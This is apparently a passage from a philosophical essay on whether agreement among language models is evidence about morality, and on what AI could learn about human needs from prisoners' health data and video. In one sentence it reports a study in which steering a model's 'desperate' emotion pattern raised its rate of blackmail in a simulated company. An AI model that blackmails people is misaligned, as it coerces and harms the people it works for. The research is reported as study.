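The odds that the act is wrong would then be about 177,000 to 1. This is a mistake because it counts the consensus ten times. If the consensus is wrong about this act, nearly all the models will be wrong with it. We have to calculate the chance of getting all ten verdicts together:

chance of ten "wrong" verdicts if the act is wrong = 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.479

chance of ten "wrong" verdicts if it is not = 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.120

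The number 0.05¹⁰ is about one in ten trillion, so we can ignore the terms that contain it. The remaining terms both contain 0.95¹⁰, which cancels and leaves 0.8/0.2. The correct odds are about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

| Models that condemn the act | Odds if we treat them as independent | Correct odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 to 1 | 3.35 to 1 |
| 2 | 11.2 to 1 | 3.96 to 1 |
| 3 | 37.5 to 1 | 4.00 to 1 |
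| 10 | 177,000 to 1 | 4.00 to 1 |

Two or three models are enough to make us almost certain what the consensus is, and the others add nothing. Even if one of the ten had accepted the act, the odds would still be about 4 to 1.

If we already knew that the consensus condemned the act, our odds that it is wrong would be 4 to 1 before we asked any model. The chance that all ten models would agree with the consensus is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, whether or not the act is wrong. Their verdicts would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged.

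### Whether a copied opinion can count

Philosophers with different views on how to respond to disagreement mostly accept the principle behind this calculation. Barnett quotes two of them in *Belief Dependence* (2019). Adam Elga thinks it uncontroversial that we should revise our view in response to another opinion only to the extent that we think it independent of those we have already counted. Thomas Kelly, who rejects much of what Elga says about disagreement, agrees that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

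Jennifer Lackey challenged this principle in 2013. Barnett explains the dispute with a case in which you are cheating on a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are about equally good at logic. Anna has one answer and Beth and Chad have another, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Most people think Chad's answer gives you no extra reason to side with Beth.

Lackey replies that this depends on how Chad copied. If he checked Beth's work, or at least considered whether she was reliable before he relied on her, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he copied blindly, he was irrational and so was not Beth's equal as a thinker. We can discount his answer for that reason, without any special principle about dependent opinions.

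Barnett answers with a case in which nobody copies or behaves irrationally. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken by its strut, and Dawn tells it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn judges that a certain chicken is female, and the millions judge that it is male. You should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions all used the same method and so were bound to agree with one another. This holds even if they discovered their method separately.

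On Barnett's account, one opinion depends completely on another if we could have predicted the first with certainty from the second. This also explains what is right in Lackey's examples. If Chad has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake of Beth's, we can't be sure in advance that he will agree with her, so his agreement is some evidence for her answer. If he only confirms that she is usually reliable, that finding is evidence for her answer, but his writing the same answer adds no further evidence.

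The models in the worked example are not completely dependent, because they slip 5% of the time. Barnett discusses a similar case in which Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. We can't predict his answer with certainty, but once we know Beth's answer, we learn only about the die from his.

Barnett's account seems better suited to language models than Lackey's, because we can apply it without deciding whether a model is rational. It also shows what a model would have to do for its agreement to matter. Suppose that a model always agrees with the consensus when the consensus is correct, but has a 50% chance of disagreeing when it is mistaken. Given that the consensus condemns the act, the odds that the act is wrong are 4 to 1. The model is twice as likely to agree if the act is wrong as if it is not, so its agreement raises the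 odds to 8 to 1. Agreement from a second model would raise them to 16 to 1 if that model had a 50% chance of catching mistakes the first one missed, but would leave them at 8 to 1 if both missed the same ones.

### What pooling can add

A derived opinion can also be useful to someone who doesn't know the opinions behind it. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn asks three friends who work independently and adopts the majority's answer. If each friend is right 60% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. Dawn is then more reliable than any one of them, although her answer adds no evidence for someone who has seen all three of theirs.

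In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if judges decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

If the judges recognize wrong acts and permissible acts equally well, one judge's verdict has a ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, while the majority's has a ratio of 98/2, or 49. A model that repeated the majority's verdict 95% of the time would be right about 93% of the time, with a ratio of about 14. Someone who could not poll the judges would learn much more from the model than from any one judge.

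But human moral judges are not independent. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right on 80% of questions, but a prejudice they all grew up with cuts this to 20% on the rest. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority, however, is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right only about 80% of the time. Its ratio falls from 49 to 4, the same as the consensus in the worked example, and adding more judges with the same prejudice would not raise it.

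Models can also be useful by deriving consequences that nobody has noticed. Everything in a proof follows from its axioms, yet mathematicians learn from proofs. Similarly, people may accept a principle about unnecessary pain and the evidence that fish feel pain without connecting the two. They can learn something new from a model that makes the connection, even if both premises came from them.

If a conclusion needs two premises that are each 90% likely to be true, valid reasoning guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 80% likely. When ten models that do not all make the same mistakes reach the same conclusion, we may be more confident that the reasoning is sound, but their agreement does not make the premises any more likely.

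### How often models make the same mistakes

Testing whether models make the same mistakes requires questions with agreed answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made the models.

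Models can agree on wrong answers even more often when the questions are specialized. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes did not reliably show which one to trust.

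Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a group of models provides. Nine models from seven companies had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and used a standard formula from survey research:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

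Here k is the number of models and c is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err together. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. Across three sets of questions, Kohli estimated that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

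On the main set of questions, the majority of the nine models was right 72% of the time, whereas it would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

The correlation in the worked example is higher, at 0.73, so by the same formula its ten models are worth about 1.3 votes. Real models can be this correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three leading models on 568 forecasting questions. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually about 0.1 to 0.3.

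Choosing models from different companies may not avoid the problem. In Kohli's study, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used linear probes to detect whether 15 models internally classed claims as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

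The reason is that shared errors depend on how often each model errs as well as on the correlation. If each model accepts a fraction p of false claims and the correlation is c, then:

chance that both accept a false claim = p² + c × p × (1 − p)

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, 9.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% if the correlation were 0.26. Using more diverse models helps a little, but using more accurate ones would help more.

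Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key, which would be useful in ethics. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. Researchers could likewise look for acts that several models call both wrong and permissible. But the test cannot detect models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, or Kelly and McGrath's random killer, because they do not contradict themselves.

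Similarities in open-ended writing are weaker evidence of dependence than the shared wrong answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that different models produce strikingly similar responses even when a request has no single right answer. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that it compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts. Any two writers' metaphors about time will resemble each other more than they resemble writing about something else. Some similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this.

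### Moral verdicts across models and languages

Nobody can measure moral errors in the same way without assuming which verdicts are correct, but researchers can compare models with people. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral questions to three frontier models and to human annotators, with three people answering each question. Each model matched the human majority on 88% or 89% of the questions. The people agreed with one another 88% of the time, and the models did so 91% of the time.

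The last figure is higher than we would expect from the worked example. If two models each matched the majority 89% of the time and departed from it independently, they would agree on 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80%, of questions with two possible answers. Some of the extra agreement may come from questions that divided the annotators. But the models' reasons were also more alike than people's. When they called an everyday act wrong, they chose from a list of ten moral principles to explain why. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap was 0.69 between models, 0.42 between people and 0.35 between people and models.

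Models therefore seem to share tendencies in moral judgment that do not come simply from the human majority. In the worked example, this would mean that the models err together. If they always did, all ten would provide only as much evidence as one, and the odds would be 3.35 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Shared tendencies could also be mistaken for moral insight. If models departed from human opinion independently, ten of them would almost never all condemn an act that the consensus accepts. If we assumed such independence and all ten did condemn the act, we might take their agreement as evidence of a discovery, but a shared tendency to answer "no", for example, could also explain it.

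Models do not agree about everything. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 scenarios to five frontier models with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. All five gave the same verdict on 79 of them. On the other 21, most of which philosophers also dispute, they agreed about as often as they would by chance. We would expect this if models learned their verdicts from human writing, where some questions are settled and others are not. A realist could also say that models disagree about the same cases as people do because those cases really are difficult.

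When Madur switched reasoning on, the average number of agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur had selected these scenarios because the models disagreed about them, so some of the rise may be chance. Greater agreement also does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. In Kohli's study, asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46, and the majority's accuracy fell from 72% to 69%.

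*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes another way for agreement to grow without new evidence. Qwen 2.5 agreed with the other models much less than they agreed with each other. When researchers changed the wording of a scenario and at least one model changed its verdict, agreement between the models rose by 1.8 percentage points on average. Often an outlier had moved towards the most common verdict.

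Asking models in several languages may not bring in separate human traditions. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models in six languages and found that their verdicts often changed with the language, but did not reliably move closer to what speakers of that language think. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with judgments collected from native speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The reasons varied less than the verdicts. One model that Farid and colleagues studied closely gave mainly utilitarian reasons in every language except Hindi.

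Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave models dilemmas in English and Chinese and independently varied the language in which the models had to explain their answers. The language of the explanation accounted for about twice as much of the variation in verdicts as the language of the question. A translated question may therefore test a model's habits in one language more than it samples the opinions of the people who speak it.

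*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) reports a similar result for the morals that models draw from stories. Nearly all the models varied less across languages than people did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" or its equivalent in 12 of 14 languages. The models' morals also matched people's less well, so the sameness may partly reflect weak answers. Either way, when a model gives the same verdict in English and Hindi, that does not show that English speakers and Hindi speakers agree.

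Two models can give predictably similar verdicts without copying particular sentences, because both learned general patterns from similar texts. Barnett's chicken experts did not copy one another either. Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 responses to training text and found that only about 3% of the wording matched it exactly.

### What convergence could tell us

Lazar asks whether we would learn anything about the basis of moral concepts if models trained differently came to represent them similarly. There is already some evidence that they do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* describes 14 models from four families, made by American, French and Chinese developers. Inside these models, posts from an internet forum separated into moral categories much as human readers had sorted them. Versions that had only been pretrained already showed this pattern. Reblitz-Richardson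 likewise found similar arrangements of moral categories in models with two quite different internal designs.

The models differ in design but learn from similar writing, so we should expect them to find similar patterns in it whether or not there are moral facts. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is therefore close to 1. Changing a model's design is like giving the same letter to another translator. If the translations agree, we can be more confident about what the letter says, but no more confident that its writer told the truth. In this respect the models' agreement differs from the agreement among Perrin's measurements, to which a realist might compare it.

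Lazar also asks whether a system without feelings that was good at moral judgment would be a counterexample to sentimentalism, the view that moral judgment depends on feelings. A sentimentalist could similarly reply that such a system learned from people who have feelings, so its success would not show that anyone without feelings could have made those judgments first.

Convergence would be more informative if the models' training texts were independent. Researchers could train one model on Chinese writing and another on European writing, both from before the two traditions had much contact. If both models reached the same unexpected conclusion about a case that neither set of writers had discussed, neither a shared corpus nor a local upbringing could explain it. The experiment would be difficult because there may be too few old texts to train a capable model.

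Even so, the result could not rebut Street's evolutionary argument. However carefully researchers chose the texts, humans would have written all of them, and the models could inherit any errors that humans share.

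## What an AI could observe about human needs

An AI could learn about people from physical measurements as well as from writing. A wrist monitor that measures how well a prisoner sleeps gives the same reading whatever anyone believes about punishment. If goodness consists in meeting human needs, as Boyd thinks, such readings bear on moral questions. An AI that studied them might learn moral facts without relying on moral intuitions, whether ours or those it distilled from human writing.

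### Evidence about solitary confinement

Suppose a prison service wants to know whether to keep using solitary confinement as a punishment. It gives an AI years of health records, interviews with prisoners and staff, and the results of a trial in which half of its prisons, chosen at random, stopped using the punishment.

The records would probably show a link between confinement and self-harm. The systematic review *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* describes research by Kaba and colleagues (2014) on 134,188 inmates of New York jails. The odds of self-harm were about ten times as high for inmates who had been in disciplinary confinement as for other inmates.

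This does not yet show that solitary confinement causes self-harm, because guards may send mentally ill prisoners there more often. *Psychosis and self-harm in prison* cites a meta-analysis which found that prisoners with a current psychiatric illness are nearly eight times as likely to harm themselves. Suppose that solitary made no difference, and that 8% of ill prisoners and 1% of healthy ones harmed themselves. If half the prisoners in solitary and a tenth of the others were ill, the rates of self-harm would be 4.5% in solitary (0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 1%) and 1.7% elsewhere (0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1%), so solitary would seem to multiply the risk by about 2.6. Even if everyone in solitary were ill and nobody else was, it would seem to multiply the risk only by 8. Mental illness alone therefore could not explain a tenfold difference, though several such factors together might.

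*Public Health and Prisons* notes that some American states treat self-harm in prison as a crime or a breach of the rules. Self-harm may therefore lead to solitary confinement, as well as result from it. The AI could compare dates to see which came first. The trial would help more, because choosing prisons by lot tends to make the two groups similar, but real evidence is rarely this good. *Environmental risk factors for self-harm during imprisonment* (Stephenson, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes high-quality evidence on solitary confinement as limited, and the pilot study it reports included only 149 prisoners.

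Some prisoners might injure themselves to get out of solitary confinement and into a hospital wing. This would be evidence of how badly they wanted to leave, even if staff dismissed it as manipulation. Escapes by enslaved people were similar evidence about slavery.

### What the AI would take from people

The AI could find patterns in this material that no person had noticed, but it would depend on human beings for most of the observations.

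| Evidence | What the AI could find out for itself | What it would take from people |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | Whether injuries became more common after confinement began | That staff noticed the injuries and described them correctly |
| Interviews | Whether prisoners in different places describe similar changes | What each prisoner noticed about his own mind |
| Trial results | How much the two groups of prisons differed | Which outcomes were worth measuring |
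| Wrist monitors and video | How much prisoners slept, moved and spoke | What sleeplessness or pacing usually means |

Few entries in the right-hand column are moral judgments. A doctor can describe a wound accurately whether or not she thinks the prisoner deserved solitary. If Street is right that evolution distorted our moral intuitions, it doesn't follow that it also distorted our descriptions of wounds. This evidence is therefore largely independent of moral intuitions, though it still depends on people.

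Moral beliefs can still get into the data. An officer who records an injury as a breach of the rules has already judged it. Researchers also decide what is worth counting, as British officials did when they judged emancipation by sugar production. The AI could correct some of these distortions by comparing officers' reports with doctors' notes and data from wrist monitors, but it could do little about a harm that nobody had measured or mentioned.

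### Judging from video

An AI would depend less on human descriptions if it could watch what happened. Most tests of models' moral judgment instead use short written cases. Lazar argues that anyone who has summarized a real situation in fewer than 500 words has already done most of the work of noticing what matters.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) made written cases harder by adding distractions, including irrelevant details and a surrounding chat transcript. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, they report that models picked out largely the same morally relevant features with and without the distractions, although Lazar reports that the distractions completely confused one very small model. But even in these cases, the relevant features were already described in words.

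In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used video clips recorded by people who wore cameras during everyday activities, such as mowing a lawn or playing badminton. For each of 190 clips, a researcher watched about five seconds leading up to a decision, then listed the visible facts, the reasons those facts gave the camera wearer, and several reasonable next actions. The researcher then checked the list against a further ten seconds of video. Each clip took 30 to 45 minutes to annotate.

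Twelve models received still frames from the same five seconds. In the main tests, they had to suggest actions and give reasons for them. Li and colleagues scored how well the answers matched the human lists of actions (A) and facts (F), and whether the models had connected the right facts and reasons to each action (S). They combined the scores for each clip as follows:

R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

Because the formula multiplies the scores, a model cannot easily make up for a low score with higher ones. Scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 give an R of about 0.25, whereas their ordinary average is 0.3.

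GPT-5.2 did best of the twelve, with an average R of 0.385. GPT-5.4 scored 0.553 when it worked from the annotation instructions, but it had also helped to check the human lists. The models usually did best on facts and worst on actions. In one clip, the camera wearer holds out a shuttlecock to a player standing nearby while others wait across the net, but Qwen3-VL-8B suggested serving it over the net.

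These scores don't show whether models are better or worse at this than people, because the study has no human baseline. Three people did answer questions about 30 of the clips, and the actions they chose matched the lists with an average score of 0.257. The models scored between 0.281 and 0.386 on the full set when they had to name a single action. Li and colleagues warn against comparing these figures, because the people saw continuous video rather than selected frames and nobody had checked whether they knew the activities.

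A low score also does not always mean a bad answer. Li and colleagues reviewed 216 actions with low or middling scores and found that some were reasonable but missing from the lists. Annotators who independently labelled the same 20 clips agreed much more about the facts (0.82) than about the best action (0.61).

The scores for facts matter most for an AI that is supposed to observe human needs. Judging by those scores, models often seem able to recognize what is happening in a scene. But the reasons in the lists concern politeness and privacy as well as safety, and five seconds of video cannot show how anyone's life is going, since a prisoner's health, for example, may decline over months. The scores also measure agreement with human annotators, so even a perfect score would not show that a model had noticed something people had missed.

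### Whether recognizing suffering requires feeling

Boyd counts introspection and sympathy as kinds of observation. A prisoner can notice that he is losing the ability to concentrate. A visitor can imagine herself in his cell and realize that he must long for company, even if he never mentions it. An AI could not draw on its own experience of loneliness to imagine being in the cell. Even if it could observe its own states reliably, they would reveal little about what humans need.

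Some philosophers argue that feeling pain teaches people why pain is bad and why it is wrong to inflict it. If so, an AI without feelings could know that prisoners plead and injure themselves, and that people call this suffering, but not why it is bad. It would be like someone who knows from a price list that a painting is valuable but has never seen it.

The opposing view is that reports and behaviour are enough. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* compares them to a high fever, which is a sign of flu but does not prove that a patient has it. Reports and behaviour are signs of pain in the same way, even though a stoical person can hide pain and an actor can fake it. Doctors also routinely recognize and treat conditions they have never had.

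People born unable to feel pain provide a partial test. Danziger and colleagues scanned their brains while they watched others in pain. *Walking a fine line* reports that two brain regions responded both in them and in people who can feel pain. Areas at the front of their brains were also active, and *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* suggests that they may have relied more on working out the other person's point of view.

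This supports the view that a person can understand a kind of suffering without having experienced it. It doesn't show that a system with no feelings could, because people who have never felt a burn have still felt fear and grief. According to *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation*, they also feel distress when they see pictures of injuries.

Boyd thinks people normally need sympathy to recognize how others are faring, but he allows that a nonhuman system might use a powerful theory of human psychology instead. He suspects that some sociopaths and con artists already do. Clinical research fits this suggestion, since *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* reports that psychopaths are at least as good as other people at working out what others think and feel, but lack the usual emotional response. Boyd accepts that a nonhuman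 system could understand the facts about goodness and be entirely indifferent to them. On his view, an AI's lack of feeling might affect its response to suffering more than its knowledge of it.

Whether he is right depends partly on what goodness is. If goodness consists in meeting needs, an AI can know what is bad about solitary confinement by knowing which needs it frustrates. But if suffering is bad simply because of how it feels, an AI without feelings could still know which punishments are bad but would not fully understand why.

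An AI without sympathy would also lose a source of hypotheses. A sympathetic visitor may suspect a need that no prisoner has put into words, whereas an AI that relies on reports would do worst with people who cannot describe their condition. But sympathy often fails when people are very different from us, or when we gain from their suffering. The AI would probably make different mistakes from the visitor, so each could usefully check the other.

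### Emotion-like states in models

Models may have something like emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They chose 171 words for emotions and for each one had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character experiencing it. They compared the model's internal activity across these stories and found a characteristic pattern for each emotion.

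The patterns responded to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, raising the dose from a safe to a dangerous level changed how active the patterns were. The patterns also influenced what the model did. In a simulated company, strengthening the pattern for "desperate" and weakening the one for "calm" raised the model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions and stress that the states do not imply subjective experience. They think the model learned most of what it represents about emotions because this helped it predict human writing. A frustrated customer, for example, writes differently from a satisfied one.

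The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even the term "functional emotions" claims too much. They point out that fear narrows people's attention and speeds up their decisions, and that these changes last for a while. They see no such reorganization in Claude and conclude that it has learned to represent emotion concepts. They would want evidence of lasting changes in how the system processes information, but would not require a body or conscious feeling. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes testing whether the states follow the system's own history in ways that human writing about emotions cannot fully explain.

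An AI might be able to notice that a prisoner is desperate without having emotions of its own. A concept of desperation learned from human writing could be enough. That concept would be part of the theory of psychology that Boyd thought could replace sympathy. But the AI would have learned that theory from what people say about their feelings, including their common mistakes.

Lazar asks whether emotion-like circuits behind a model's moral judgments would support sentimentalism. They would support it only weakly, because people tend to condemn what upsets them, and a model trained on their writing would learn to connect condemnation with being upset whether or not moral judgment requires feeling.

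### Access through other people

An AI that depends on people's reports can still have what Boyd calls epistemic access to human needs. The causal links that provide this access include the passing on of roughly true beliefs and deference to experts. Most people have never seen the inside of a solitary cell, but they can know that isolation harms prisoners because prisoners noticed the harm and told doctors and researchers, who wrote about it. An AI can learn this from the same writing.

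Boyd thinks knowledge depends on how people criticize, test and revise their beliefs, not only on how they first acquired them. A model whose training has ended is like the woman with frozen beliefs in Sayre-McCord's example, because the intuition it learned in training about solitary confinement will stay the same whatever happens in prisons. An AI that studies prisoners' new health records has better access to their needs, because a change in their condition can change its conclusions.

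This access could get worse if people began to defer to the AI. Suppose prison doctors relied on its summaries when writing their reports, and developers then trained its successor on those reports. A mistake in the summaries would then appear in the training data as if it were new medical evidence. To prevent this, someone would have to keep examining prisoners and listening to them.

If Boyd is right about goodness, an AI could have access to moral facts, but largely through what people tell it. A child who hears that people need company has sometimes been lonely, and can compare what she hears with what she felt. An AI has no human needs of its own, so it can't make that comparison.

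### Where the data run out

Someone who believes that murderers deserve to suffer could accept every finding about solitary confinement and regard the suffering as the point of the punishment. This person rejects Boyd's theory of goodness, and the prison records do not show that they are wrong. This illustrates Lenman's point that observation cannot settle what goodness is. Jeremy Bentham thought goodness was pleasure, while G. E. Moore emphasized friendship and the experience of beauty, and the AI would look for different data depending on which theory it used.

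A simple calculation shows how this limits what the AI can learn:

chance that confinement is wrong = (chance Boyd is right × chance confinement does more harm than good to human needs) + (chance he is wrong × chance confinement is wrong on some other theory)

Suppose we think there is a 60% chance that Boyd is right, a 50% chance that confinement does more harm than good, and a 50% chance that confinement is wrong if Boyd is mistaken. The chance that confinement is wrong is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50%. If the AI's evidence makes us 99% sure that confinement does more harm than good, the chance that it is wrong rises to about 79%. Even perfect evidence would raise it only to 80%, unless the evidence also mattered on the other theories. It usually would, because most moral theories count suffering against a punishment. But the chance could not reach 100% as long as the person who wants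 murderers to suffer might be right.

The AI could test parts of Boyd's theory. If human goods support one another, as he claims, prisoners who lose all company should also tend to lose sleep, health and the ability to run their own lives. Historical texts might show how far human needs have influenced the use of the word "good". Evidence of both kinds would make Boyd's account more plausible, but it would not rule out its rivals.

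Lenman finds a similar gap in Sam Harris's *The Moral Landscape* (2010), which argues that science can determine human values. Harris asks readers to compare a world where everyone is happy with one where everyone is miserable. The comparison appeals to moral intuition, and Lenman adds that it shows at most that well-being is one thing we should value.

Boyd is more cautious, and offers his theory only as a plausible example. He would choose between it and its rivals by reflective equilibrium, in which moral intuitions have a limited but legitimate role. An AI that took its theory of goodness from Boyd would therefore still rely partly on human moral intuitions, even if every fact it used about prisoners came from a wrist monitor.
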